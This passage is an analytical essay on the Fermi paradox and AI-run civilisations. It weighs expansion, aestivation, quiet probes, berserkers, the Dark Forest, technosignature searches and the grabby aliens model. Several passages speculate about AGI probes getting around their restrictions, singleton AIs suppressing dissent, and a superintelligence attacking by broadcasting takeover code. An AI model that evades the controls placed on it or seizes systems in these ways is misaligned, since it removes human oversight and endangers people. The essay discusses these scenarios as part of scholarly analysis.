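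*We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, a discussion on LessWrong, argues against Rees and Livio that a machine aggressive enough to kill its makers would probably expand afterwards. This is a familiar objection to hostile AI as an explanation of the Fermi paradox, but Rees and Livio say only that machines will overtake their makers, not that they will kill them.

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov gives a different reason for machines not to expand. In a 2026 article for the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, he argues that civilisations become too complicated for their makers to govern, so they leave more and more strategic decisions to AI. According to Ivliev, Popov thinks a rational AI would find large-scale expansion unattractive if the main reasons for it were prestige or romance. Universe Today adds conquest to the motives such an AI would reject. Ivliev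 traces part of this idea to a 1988 chapter by Rudolf Albrecht, who thought that the technology needed to conquer space might change people's reasons for wanting to conquer it, and that humans might become passengers in systems they had built.

Popov's argument applies well to planting flags, sending heroic crews and building interstellar empires. But rationality helps an AI choose how to pursue a goal without determining what the goal should be. If its makers wanted their descendants to live among the stars for romantic reasons, an AI that served them faithfully would look for an efficient way to achieve that. Ivliev similarly replies that an AI could reject an empire and still approve of small probes for research and backups. His reply is convincing for a few probes, though the limits on his survival argument mean that the probes may never travel far.

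The mathematician Daniel Vallstrom reaches a similar conclusion to Rees and Livio from almost the opposite premise, that evolution will continue among machines. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024), he explains morality as a set of adaptations to problems of cooperation. He argues that evolving AIs would face the same pressures as living things, and expects them to become cooperative. As a society becomes safer and richer, it benefits more from cooperation and less from extra resources, so it may have no incentive to settle entire galaxies.

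Williams (2023), in *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?*, describes three further reasons that Vallstrom gives for doubting that evolution favours rapid reproduction:

- Creatures on a surface take up room, so those in the middle have to travel further and further to find an empty place. Their numbers cannot keep growing exponentially.
- A species that multiplies faster than its resources allow may do worse than one that reproduces slowly.
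- Culture can reduce reproduction too. The number of human births per year peaked in 2012, and Vallstrom expects the population to start falling within a few generations.

The point about space is correct, but space only limits how fast the population grows, and settlers can still spread across the whole galaxy. If they advance across a flat galaxy at a constant speed, the area they occupy grows with the square of the time, which is much slower than exponential growth. At 1% of the speed of light, they would still cross the galaxy in ten million years.

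Cooperation doesn't require a civilisation to stay in its own planetary system. A cooperative society could send probes into empty systems without taking anything from anyone, or could expand together with its neighbours. Vallstrom's argument from diminishing returns is stronger, but it works only if the benefit of another star falls below the value of the very few resources needed to reach it.

He also suggests that powerful AIs might instead prepare for the distant future, when the universe runs out of usable energy, by gathering galaxies into larger clusters and slowing the waste of fuel in stars. Williams presents this as a prediction that astronomers may one day be able to test. But to rearrange galaxies, an AI would have to reach them or at least send machines there. If Vallstrom's AIs have such projects, they have a reason to expand far beyond the Milky Way.

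### Turning inward

Machines might also find more to gain by staying home than by expanding. In 2012 the futurist John Smart proposed the transcension hypothesis, which Ivliev summarises as a move inward to dense, efficient computation. Smart goes further in his subtitle, claiming that sufficiently advanced civilisations "invariably leave our universe". In 2008 the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković had already contrasted civilisations that try to expand, like empires, with those that try to make the best use of what they have, like city-states.

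Fast machines have a good reason to stay close together. A signal crosses a three-metre computer in ten billionths of a second but takes twenty years to travel to a star ten light years away and back. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a human would experience that delay as twenty million years, so a colony there would contribute almost nothing to its conversations.

The colony might also become unrecognisable. *exponential solitude*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that any two civilisations developing at different speeds could be at a similar level of development only briefly, and compares contact between them to humans trying to communicate with oysters. A similar gap could open between a fast-changing civilisation and its own colonies, which would make the colonies less useful and perhaps more dangerous.

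Ivliev replies that a civilisation can concentrate on computing at home and still devote a tiny share of its resources to probes. He thinks it would forgo sending backups only if computing at home were the better use of every unit of energy, which would require either no risk of local disaster or no concern for the long term. He overlooks the possibility that sending a backup is more dangerous than having none. Even so, Smart's hypothesis has to hold "invariably" to explain the silence, and it is hard to see why a preference for dense computers would stop every civilisation from sending even a few probes.

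### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues think machines might spread through the galaxy and then go to sleep. They call this aestivation, a word for sleeping through a hot season. Their argument starts from a result in physics called Landauer's limit. Erasing one bit of information in surroundings at temperature *T* uses at least this much energy:

$$E_{\text{bit}} = kT \ln 2$$

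Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Halving the temperature doubles the number of bits that the same energy can erase. Space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and the expansion of the universe will cool it to about 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees in roughly 1.4 trillion years. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could perform about 10<sup>30</sup> times as much computation as it could today.

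A computer can, in principle, perform reversible operations without using any energy. But it must use energy to erase information when it corrects errors or clears its memory, so Sandberg and colleagues expect that even the most advanced civilisation would eventually run out of energy.

The aestivation hypothesis requires civilisations that arise well before humanity, control large regions of space, defend them against rivals and coordinate their own members. At least some must choose to aestivate and be almost invisible while they do. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilisation could also aestivate without expanding, but this would not answer Fermi's question. The hypothesis is therefore consistent with instrumental convergence, because these civilisations value resources enough to secure them first and use them later. In this case, *x* is high and *v* is low.

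The wait also has to be very safe. A 10<sup>30</sup>-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years equals growth of about one part in 20 billion per year. If the annual chance of losing everything is higher than one in 20 billion, waiting reduces the expected amount of computation. Sandberg and colleagues argue that mature civilisations will have reduced their risks to a minimum, and that a mind that switches itself off will not experience the delay. But the civilisation must still protect its stores from accidents and thieves for about a hundred times the present age of the universe.

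In 2019 the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel, with Robin Hanson, challenged the physics behind the idea that a civilisation could compute more by waiting for the universe to cool. To erase a bit, a computer has to move the bit's disorder somewhere else. They point out that the universe already contains enormous stores of matter and energy that are far from their most disordered state. A civilisation can move one bit of disorder into such a store for each bit it erases, whatever the temperature of space, so it gains nothing by waiting.

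Sandberg and colleagues recognised that a civilisation could erase information by using up something other than energy, such as a collection of particles with ordered spins. But they assumed that making such a store would usually take work unless the civilisation found one in nature. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel reply that such stores are plentiful in nature. If they are right, the supposed 10<sup>30</sup>-fold gain disappears, along with the main reason to sleep.

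Without that gain, a civilisation that waits also loses resources, because stars are using up fuel it could have used or saved. A sleeping civilisation with large territories should therefore try to stop them. Sandberg and colleagues accept this and predict that we should find civilisations suppressing natural processes that waste resources that would be valuable later. They treat looking for this suppression as the main way to test the hypothesis.

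### The dangers of growth

A civilisation might want to expand but decide that it is too dangerous. In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that unrestrained self-replicating probes could spread through the galaxy like an infection. They argued that advanced civilisations may therefore avoid building them. This danger is an example of the risk *r* that Ivliev's condition leaves out, although he discusses the warning elsewhere in his paper.

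The risk that at least one probe will lose its limit on reproduction grows with the number of copies. If probes copied themselves until there was one for each of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, and each copy had a one in a billion chance of losing that limit, about a hundred would lose it. Any of them could multiply and outnumber the rest. To keep the chance of even one such failure below 1%, the chance per copy would have to be below one in ten trillion.

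A civilisation could probably keep accidental changes to its self-copying probes very rare. Sandberg and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can preserve information as accurately as anyone wants. Deliberate changes are harder to prevent, because a probe with AGI may be able to get around its restrictions. A careful civilisation therefore has a strong reason not to send intelligent probes that can copy themselves.

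Ivliev suggests limiting how often probes can reproduce, inspecting the copies and giving the home civilisation a way to shut them down. Probes that cannot copy themselves would be safer still. But if even one civilisation ignored or miscalculated the danger, its probes could become the infection that Sagan and Newman feared. The more dangerous the probes are, the harder it is to explain why no such infection has reached us, unless almost no civilisation launches them.

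Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum described a more general danger in 2009. In their sustainability solution, civilisations that grow too quickly collapse, while those that last grow slowly or not at all. Rapid growth cannot continue for long. If humanity's energy use rose by 1% a year, it would match the sun's entire output after about 3,100 years. Less than 2,600 years after that, humanity would need the output of every star in the galaxy. The galaxy is 100,000 light years across, so ships could not reach new stars nearly fast enough to meet that demand.

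But an expanding civilisation doesn't need to grow nearly that fast. It could go from one star to a hundred billion in ten million years by growing only 0.00025% a year, too slowly for anyone living in it to notice. Sustainability may explain why civilisations do not spread quickly across the galaxy, but it explains the absence of visitors only if they stop growing altogether.

In a related 2022 proposal, Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett reason that a civilisation whose growth keeps accelerating needs major innovations at shorter and shorter intervals. Eventually a crisis arrives before the next innovation, and the civilisation burns out. A civilisation that sees this coming might instead give up growth and aim for stability. Burnout would reduce *s*, the chance of a lasting successor, and choosing stability would reduce *x*.

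AGI might produce innovations quickly enough to postpone burnout, or it might accelerate the growth that causes it. In the latter case, the civilisation may still have time to launch probes before it collapses, because at its peak this would take only a small share of its resources.

### One exception is enough

Hart's objection to spiritual contemplation on Vega applies to all these explanations. Most civilisations might well stay at home, but it is much harder to believe that all of them would. Williams reports that Landis assumes no "uniformity of motive" among civilisations, and Ivliev considers it unrealistic that every advanced civilisation refused to send probes. As with the other filters, the objection is weaker if *N* is small, because a common preference for staying at home could then be enough, even if some machines did not share it.

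The exception also doesn't have to be a whole civilisation. On a planet where many groups can build probes, any one of them may send some out against the wishes of the rest. Let *g* be the number of groups able to launch, and let *h* be the chance per year that any one of them does so. If they act independently, the chance that the civilisation has started to expand after *t* years is

$$x = 1 - e^{-ght}$$

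The table shows the result after ten million years.

| Who can launch probes | Groups (*g*) | Chance per group per year (*h*) | Chance of expansion (*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent groups | 1,000 | 1 in a billion | more than 99.99% |
| One authority that sometimes changes its mind | 1 | 1 in a billion | 1% |
| One authority with a nearly permanent policy | 1 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% |

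AGI could move a civilisation from the top row to the bottom one. A single system might control every launcher, detect anyone trying to build another, and keep the same policy for millions of years. Bostrom calls a civilisation with a single decision-making authority at the top a singleton. Sandberg and colleagues consider singletons plausible because a singleton could prevent small groups from destroying everyone, by accident or on purpose. If Sotos is right about biotechnology, most civilisations without such control may not survive for long. The survivors would then tend to be civilisations that can also stop dissidents from launching probes.

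This is the best argument that AGI makes exceptions rarer, because it removes the assumption that every civilisation contains a few adventurers who will eventually leave. The machines could also extend the policy to their colonies, since Sandberg and colleagues expect that decisions made before launch could remain in force after the colonies lose contact.

But the table applies only if the authority wants to stay at home. If its policy is to expand, the same control prevents anybody from stopping it, and *x* is close to 1. AGI would replace a thousand separate decisions within each civilisation with one decision that is very hard to reverse. Across the galaxy, *x* would then be roughly the share of these systems that choose to expand. With 10,000 civilisations, that share would have to be below about one in 14,000 for an even chance that none expands.

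Even if a single AI ran each planet, the AIs on different planets would not necessarily agree. They would have different makers and histories, and could have become powerful millions of years apart without ever exchanging a message. The orthogonality thesis is a further reason not to expect them to share the same final goals.

Civilisations could instead agree because they all face the same facts. If it were impossible to control the descendants of intelligent probes, for instance, every competent AI might discover this and decide not to launch any. That would be a better explanation than a contemplative temperament, because separate civilisations could reach the same conclusion without contact. But machines with very different goals would still all have to decide against launching. An AI that wanted the galaxy to be full of any kind of life might not mind if its probes evolved into something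 else.

An older civilisation might also prevent others from expanding. Sandberg and colleagues consider how a civilisation that controlled a large region might deal with younger ones inside it. It would have to limit their technology or eventually admit them into its own system. One civilisation's policy could then apply to thousands of planets, so the civilisations on them would no longer make independent decisions. But the controlling civilisation could enforce that policy only if it or its machines had already spread through the region.

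## Whether an expanding machine civilisation would be noticed

If machines had already spread through our part of the galaxy, the sky would look empty only because we had overlooked them. The formula for *E* includes this possibility through *v*, the chance that we would notice a successor that expands. That chance depends on how much radio and heat the machines emit, how much hardware they leave behind, and how thoroughly we have searched.

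### Radio leakage and beacons

A civilisation can leak radio waves by accident or transmit them on purpose with a beacon. Most searches look for narrow-band signals, which put all their power into a very narrow range of frequencies, because nature rarely produces them. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, notes that most of these searches still concentrate on 1 to 3 GHz and that astronomers have only recently begun to look above 10 GHz. One search he cites, by the Breakthrough Listen project, observed 1,327 nearby stars, or about one in every 75 million stars in the galaxy.

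A civilisation's unintended radio leakage is harder to find than a deliberate beacon. According to *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026), a small number of powerful narrow-band transmitters produced most of Earth's signals from about 1930 to 1990, but most now come from a huge number of weak digital devices that spread their power across a broad band. Simulations suggest that an advanced civilisation could still detect the combined leakage from Earth's mobile networks and radar. But we would struggle to tell the same kind of leakage from natural radio sources, so the lack of detections so far is weak evidence about civilisations that aren't trying to be heard.

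### Heat from whole galaxies

Even machines that didn't use radio would give off heat when they used energy. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilisation that collected much of its star's light would have to release the energy again as infrared radiation. Astronomers call the structure that would collect the light a Dyson sphere, although it would probably be a swarm of separate objects. If machines built Dyson spheres around many of the stars in their galaxy, it would look unusually dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. The G-HAT project, described in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, looks for this excess heat in data from NASA's WISE telescope.

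In the project's fifth paper, Olivia Curtis and colleagues (2026) searched 129 nearby galaxies. They also describe three larger searches by Griffith and colleagues (an earlier G-HAT survey), the astronomer Brian Lacki, and Huang and colleagues. None of the four searches found a convincing case.

| Search | Galaxies | Share of a galaxy's starlight that machines would have to use for the search to reveal them |
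|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues, 2015 | about 100,000 | 50–80% |
| Lacki, 2016 | about 3 million | all of it, with the heat released at a very low temperature |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | about 20,000 | 1.7–2.9%, on simplified assumptions |
| Curtis and colleagues, 2026 | 129 | 4–5% in old galaxies that form few stars, about 20% in spirals |

The main difficulty is that dust warmed by young stars and by the black holes at the centres of galaxies glows in the infrared much as a Dyson sphere would. Griffith and colleagues judged galaxies by their infrared colours, so they could pick out only extreme cases. Huang and colleagues counted all of a galaxy's infrared light as possible waste heat, which gives an upper limit but could never identify a civilisation. They also left out the dustiest-looking galaxies, where waste heat would be hardest to recognise.

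Curtis and colleagues instead modelled the stars, dust and black hole of each galaxy, using its brightness in 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. They tested the method by adding various amounts of artificial waste heat to the data and checking whether they could recover it. They conclude that machines use less than 0.3% of the starlight in a typical old galaxy without a bright central black hole. But because they studied only 129 galaxies, they can say only that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies, or one in 38, contain a civilisation using a quarter of the starlight. The survey of 100,000 galaxies gives a much stricter limit on how common the very largest civilisations are. If it would have detected every galaxy whose machines used most of the starlight, fewer than about one in 33,000 galaxies contain such machines.

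These searches are good evidence that civilisations rarely take over most of a galaxy's energy supply, but they would miss civilisations that use much less. Curtis and colleagues estimate that an astronomer using their method from the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, could be confident of detecting humanity only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 15 to 30 light years of the sun.

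### Heat from single stars

Within the Milky Way, astronomers can look for Dyson spheres one star at a time. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about 5 million stars, or one in every 20,000 in the galaxy, and picked out seven candidates. All seven were red dwarfs (small, cool stars) that seemed to give off too much infrared light.

Other astronomers suspected that the extra light came from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. WISE blurs together objects that are several arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a star and a background galaxy could easily appear as one object in its images. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven stars. This supported the suspicion, because active galaxies often produce steady radio emission that we can detect,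 and red dwarfs rarely do.

The list of candidates later grew. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) examined nine of them in older images and catalogues. It reports strong evidence of a background object for two, weaker evidence for five, and no obvious sign of one for the other two, D and I.

In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to look at candidates D and E. The images showed a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, and these galaxies produced the extra infrared. A Dyson sphere would be so close to its star that even Webb would see a single point of light. Candidate D had passed the check of older data, so the fact that candidate I also passed is only weak evidence that it is a Dyson sphere.

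A swarm of collectors could also dim its star or make it flicker by passing in front of it. Garrett expects wide surveys, such as those of the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, to make systematic searches for such stars possible, so most of the searching is probably still to come.

It is unclear how long a Dyson sphere would outlast its builders. Garrett thinks such structures would probably last for millions of years. But *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) cites work by Lacki suggesting they could break up soon after maintenance stops. If so, infrared searches would mostly find machines that are still running, and would miss civilisations whose makers and machines were both gone.

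### Objects in the Solar System

Telescopes can detect a civilisation only if its light or radio waves are reaching us now, whereas an object it left on the Moon or an asteroid might survive for billions of years. Crawford illustrates the difference with an extremely optimistic Drake equation, in which one civilisation appears in the galaxy each year and lasts 1,000 years. About a thousand would exist today. The nearest would probably be several thousand light years away, and radio searches could easily have missed it. But ten billion would have existed over the galaxy's history, about one for every ten stars, and any of them might have left an object in the Solar System.

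Hardly anybody has searched the Solar System for alien artefacts. Crawford lists such searches among the things astronomers should start doing, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* calls them underdeveloped. Researchers have suggested checking detailed images of the Moon, the surfaces of asteroids, and orbits where a small object could stay for a very long time. A dead probe the size of a suitcase could be in any of these places without our knowing.

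### Garrett's detection window

In his 2024 paper, Garrett argued that AI ends civilisations within a century or two of their first radio transmissions. In his 2025 and 2026 papers, he argued instead that AI makes them hard to see. He replaces the lifetime *L* in the Drake equation with the detection window $\tau_d$, which is how long a civilisation produces traces that our present instruments could detect.

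Let *K* be a civilisation's level of technology, which Garrett assumes grows exponentially:

$$K(t) = K_0 e^{\alpha t}$$

Here $K_0$ is the level at the start, and *α* is the rate of technological acceleration per year. If technology doubles every *T* years, then *α* = ln 2 / *T*. Below some level $K_{\min}$, the civilisation's signals are too weak for us to detect. Above $K_{\max}$, it uses technology that we don't know how to look for. The time it takes to get from one to the other is

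$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln\left(\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}\right)$$

Garrett guesses that a technology improves about a millionfold between these two levels. A million is roughly twenty doublings, so the window lasts about twenty doubling times.

If a civilisation run by superintelligence doubles its technology every year, *α* is 0.69. The logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the window is 13.8 / 0.69, or about 20 years. The last column of the table uses Garrett's optimistic fractions, which again give 0.01 detectable civilisations for each year of the window.

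| Doubling time | *α* per year | Detection window | Civilisations we could detect now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years (before industry) | 0.007 | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years (late 20th century) | 0.03 | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years (early AI) | 0.14 | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year (superintelligence) | 0.69 | 20 years | 0.2 |

The length of these windows depends little on the guess that technology improves a millionfold. If it improved by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup> instead, the window in the last row would grow only from 20 years to 50. We would also be more likely to find civilisations that develop slowly, because they stay detectable for longer.

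Garrett lists several things that could keep the window open. A civilisation might leave beacons designed to run unattended for thousands of years. It might also improve its beacons instead of abandoning them, be slow to replace old equipment, or decide to stop advancing. Even if only one civilisation in 1,000 left a beacon that ran for 100,000 years, the average window would rise from 20 years to 120. Garrett says we might expect to have detected such beacons already, but this seems doubtful because astronomers have examined so few stars at so few frequencies.

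Garrett also cautions that growth has physical limits. Energy use cannot grow forever, and signals take time to cross a large network of machines, however intelligent they are. Rapid growth could also make a civilisation easier to detect by its waste heat. If its energy use doubled every year along with everything else, a civilisation that started at humanity's present level would be using as much energy as the sun emits after about 45 years. It would have stopped using recognisable radio long before then, but its waste heat would be enormous. The detection window can therefore close for good only if technology keeps improving without using much more energy. Garrett accepts that waste heat is detectable whatever technology produces it, and recommends searching for it.

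We can't tell from the radio silence which of Garrett's theories is right, because both predict very few detectable transmitters. If the machines died with their makers, that would also explain the absence of visitors, but machines that have only become hard to detect could still send probes. Garrett's fractions imply ten million civilisations over the last billion years. If most of them survived, almost all must have stayed at home or sent probes that are as hard to notice as their signals.

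### Quiet expansion

Ivliev expects a careful AI to send probes that might be that hard to notice. They would be small, stay dormant for long periods, transmit rarely, use little power and keep away from planets with life, and the AI would limit how much they copied themselves.

Waste-heat surveys could not detect these probes. Even if each probe used as much power as all of humanity does today, a billion of them, Ivliev's highest figure, would together use only about one part in 24,000 of the sun's output. The surveys can detect machines only if the machines use at least a few per cent of a galaxy's light.

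But if such probes are common, it is still strange that we haven't found one here. Ivliev argues that even one old civilisation within reach should have left artefacts in or near the Solar System, and treats their absence as evidence that no such civilisation existed. This conclusion is too strong, since he also says that a small inactive artefact could be very hard to detect. A billion probes would also reach only 1% of the galaxy's stars. If each civilisation sent that many to stars chosen at random, it would take about 70 civilisations for an even chance that at least one had reached the Solar System.

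A civilisation sending out probes probably wouldn't choose their destinations at random. As Crawford points out, anyone watching could have known for billions of years that Earth has life, and we have no evidence that anyone came to investigate. A civilisation curious enough to send a billion probes would surely send one to a planet like ours, even if it then watched from a distance.

Quiet expansion also has to be almost universal to explain the silence. Suppose that 250 civilisations have expanded within range of us, and that 1% of them are loud, meaning they visibly change the places they occupy. We should then expect to notice two or three, and the chance of noticing none is only 8%. Ivliev thinks it more likely that no old civilisation within reach ever became able to send probes than that the galaxy is full of hidden ones. That would explain the silence by a small *N* or *s* instead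 of a small *v*.

### Probes that destroy young civilisations

In the Berserker hypothesis, named after a series of novels by Fred Saberhagen, self-replicating probes stay quiet themselves and destroy the young civilisations they find. As with Bailey's hostile AI, only one civilisation would need to produce them. The astronomer David Brin observed in 1983 that this would explain both absences without requiring life to be rare or every civilisation to stay at home. AGI makes the idea more plausible, because the probes would have to recognise a civilisation, defeat it and keep to their purpose for millions of years without instructions.

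The obvious objection is that humanity is still here. In 2013 Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong concluded that even slowly multiplying Berserkers would very probably have reached and destroyed us by now. Their argument is convincing if the probes attack any planet with life, but the probes might respond only to radio, which humanity has used for about a century. A probe ten light years away would detect our signals after ten years and, at a tenth of the speed of light, take another hundred to get here. Only probes within about nine light years would have had time to arrive so far, and very few stars are that close.

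But berserkers that wait for radio signals would need to be numerous. They would need a base within 18 light years of a civilisation to reach it within 200 years of its first signals, before it could launch many probes of its own. By Ivliev's count of nearby stars, that means one base for about every 60 stars, or well over a billion bases in the galaxy.

It would be far easier to destroy a planet's life while that life was only microbes, or to leave one probe there to watch. Berserkers could have done either to Earth at any time in the last few billion years. Like Bailey's hostile AI, they would also have had to spread without leaving any trace we could see.

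### Hiding from rivals

Civilisations might also be silent because they are afraid. The Dark Forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, compares them to armed hunters in a dark wood, each of whom keeps quiet and shoots anyone they find. The economist Wim Naudé applies the hypothesis to AI in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), arguing that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an AGI, and that it will be a threat to us.

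The argument has two premises. No civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, especially when messages take years to travel between them. And a weak civilisation may suddenly become a strong one, which is more likely if it can build an AI that improves itself. Naudé turns this into a simple game:

1. Earth decides whether to broadcast or stay silent.
2. If Earth broadcasts, an alien neighbour can reply, stay silent or attack.
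3. An attack destroys Earth and removes a possible future threat to the neighbour. Every other outcome is worth nothing to either side.

The neighbour gains only by attacking, so it attacks. Earth can foresee this and therefore stays silent. Naudé suggests a superintelligence could attack without travelling, by broadcasting a program that takes over any system that runs it, or instructions for building a disguised bomb.

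This conclusion depends entirely on the payoffs. In the game, an attacker loses nothing by attacking and always succeeds, and friendly contact has no value. Naudé mentions that attacking might reveal the attacker's position to others, but the game does not include this risk. If there were a 1% chance that a third civilisation would notice and destroy the attacker, attacking would make sense only if the victim was more than 1% likely to destroy the attacker later. The victim might also have backups that survive and retaliate.

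Staying off the radio wouldn't hide Earth either, because distant astronomers could detect its life. A civilisation that feared a sudden leap in another's technology could not safely wait for a broadcast, because a signal from 1,000 light years away is 1,000 years old when it arrives. At Garrett's fastest rate, the sender's technology would have doubled a thousand times by then, if physical limits allowed it. The safest policy would be to attack living planets long before anyone on them built a radio. The more quickly AGI can make a civilisation dangerous, the harder it is to explain why frightened neighbours have spared a planet that has had detectable life for billions of years. Perhaps there are so many living planets that attacking them all would reveal the attacker, or perhaps there are no such neighbours.

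Naudé also argues that civilisations have to expand to obtain resources and defend themselves, which is hard to reconcile with hiding. He explains the absence of colonists here by gaps in settlement, humanity's early arrival and the Great Filter, rather than the Dark Forest. He acknowledges that although evolution made humans fear rivals, AIs might prefer to cooperate or avoid each other, and they might have ways of studying the galaxy from home that we can't imagine.

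The zoo hypothesis, which the astronomer John Ball named in 1973, is that other civilisations deliberately leave us alone and hide to avoid disturbing us. Crawford thinks this is the most plausible explanation for why we wouldn't see other civilisations if they were common. But he sees no reason why many separate civilisations would all obey the same rules, so he suspects civilisations are rare.

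He also suggests a way to test for civilisations that hide their probes and signals from us, because they might be unable to contain their dust. Any industry in space produces debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, out of their home system. Some would eventually drift into ours and settle in the Moon's soil.

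## Fast expansion and who is left to observe an empty sky

Machines could also escape our notice without hiding. If they travel at almost the speed of light and take over whatever they reach, they arrive soon after the first light that could reveal them. Young civilisations can then arise only in places the machines have not reached yet, and from most of those places the sky would still look empty. The silence would be a selection effect, a bias in what we observe caused by the conditions we need to exist.

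### The gap between the light and the ships

A reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* made this argument in the comments. Suppose that machines start to spread from a star 100,000 light years away, about the width of the galaxy. Their light takes 100,000 years to reach us, and ships at 0.999 of the speed of light take 100,100 years. Anyone on Earth would have only 100 years in which to see the machines coming. At half the speed of light, the ships would take 200,000 years, so the warning would last 100,000 years. In general, if *d* is the distance in light years and *β* is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light, then

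$$\text{gap in years} = d\left(\frac{1}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

The reader guessed that a civilisation takes less than 200 years to go from being detectable to building superintelligence. If its machines then leave immediately at 0.999 of the speed of light, a planet on the far side of the galaxy has about 300 years between receiving the first radio signal and the machines arriving. Earth has had life for billions of years, so it would be a big coincidence if our first century of radio fell within those 300 years.

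AGI matters here because it could make expansion prompt, reliable and fast. If civilisations waited a million years before leaving home, or if most never left, we could see them for much longer. Every civilisation could survive the arrival of superintelligence and we would still see nothing.

The length of the warning depends on the frontier's average speed, including stops. Suppose ships travel at 0.999 of the speed of light but stop every ten light years and spend 50 years building the next ones. The frontier then advances at only a sixth of the speed of light, and the warning lasts about 500,000 years. To keep the warning short, machines would have to build very quickly or launch directly at distant targets, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, and they would still face the problems of dust and braking.

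### Seen or overtaken

The faster civilisations expand, the smaller the share of them we could see coming. Light that left at any given moment in the past could have reached us by now from anywhere within a certain sphere. Ships that left at the same moment, travelling at a fraction *β* of the speed of light, could have reached us only from within a smaller sphere, with *β* times the radius and therefore *β*<sup>3</sup> times the volume. So of all the expanding civilisations whose light has had time to get here, a share *β*<sup>3</sup> would already have arrived, and we could see the rest coming. This also holds in an expanding universe, as long as civilisations start evenly throughout space and move at a constant speed relative to the galaxies they pass.

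Let *A* be the average number of expanding civilisations whose light has had time to reach a given place. In the table, *A* is 10.

| Speed (*β*) | Warning from 100,000 light years | Chance that nobody has arrived | Chance of seeing nobody, if nobody has arrived | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100,000 years | 29% | 0.02% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.9 | 11,000 years | 0.07% | 7% | 1 in 22,000 |
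| 0.99 | 1,000 years | 0.006% | 74% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.999 | 100 years | 0.005% | 97% | 1 in 22,000 |

If machines expand at 0.999 of the speed of light, almost every place they have not reached has an empty sky, but hardly any such places remain. The chance that a given place is both unreached and under an empty sky depends only on *A*, so it is the same at every speed. Another reader objected to the argument on these grounds, pointing out that colonisation of the Earth would have prevented us from observing an empty sky just as surely as the sight of an approaching frontier.

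The first reader could reply that we could never have found ourselves on a planet that machines had already taken. If the universe is large enough, some places will remain untouched, and all the young civilisations will be in them. On this view, we can ignore the tiny numbers in the third column and look only at the fourth.

### Our own date becomes the puzzle

But the second reader pointed out that most civilisations with empty skies should have appeared much earlier than we did. As time passes, machines fill more of the universe and leave less room for new civilisations.

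Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, shows that in a simplified universe where new frontiers start at a constant rate from the beginning, the expected number that have reached a given place grows with the square of time. The same is true of the number whose light has arrived, so if *A* is 10 today, it was 2.5 when the universe was half its present age. About 8% of places were untouched and dark then, compared with 0.0045% now. If civilisations were as likely to evolve on an untouched planet then as they are now, a civilisation with an empty sky would be about 1,800 times more likely to arise at that time than today. The first reader accepted that our late arrival was a worrying problem for the argument.

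Evolution might need a lot of time. Suppose that the rate at which civilisations arise on untouched planets grows with the fifth power of time, so they arose 32 times less often at half the present age. Our date would still be surprising in the example, because the machines would also have started later, and the early date would remain about 600 times more likely. With such a steep rise, civilisations with empty skies are most common when *A* is about 0.7. So our date is unsurprising if expanding civilisations are rare enough that about one should have come within sight by now, but not if they are common.

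### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) turns this balance into a model of the whole universe. It divides civilisations into loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the places they occupy, and quiet ones, which lack at least one of these traits. Each loud civilisation in the model, called "grabby", expands in every direction at a constant speed until it meets another, and no new civilisation like ours can appear inside its territory.

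In any region that nobody has taken, the chance that a grabby civilisation has started by time *t* is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{t}{k}\right)^n$$

The power *n* sets how steeply the chance rises, the constant *k* sets the timescale, and the third parameter is the speed of expansion. (Sotos used *n* differently, for the number of people able to end civilisation.)

The power law comes from the hard-steps model that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. In this model, life has to pass *n* steps, each of which would usually take much longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one step is roughly proportional to the time available, so the chance of completing all *n* is proportional to that time raised to the power *n*. The same mathematics describes cancer, where a single cell usually needs six or seven unlikely mutations.

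Hanson and colleagues estimate *n* from the history of the Earth. As with the five locks, the completed steps should be about evenly spaced, and the time left over is on average as long as each step. If the Earth is habitable for 5.4 billion years, each interval should last about 5.4/(*n* + 1) billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which gives an *n* of 3.9. The first life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives 12.5. They choose 6 as a middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible, a wide range based on only two intervals on one planet.

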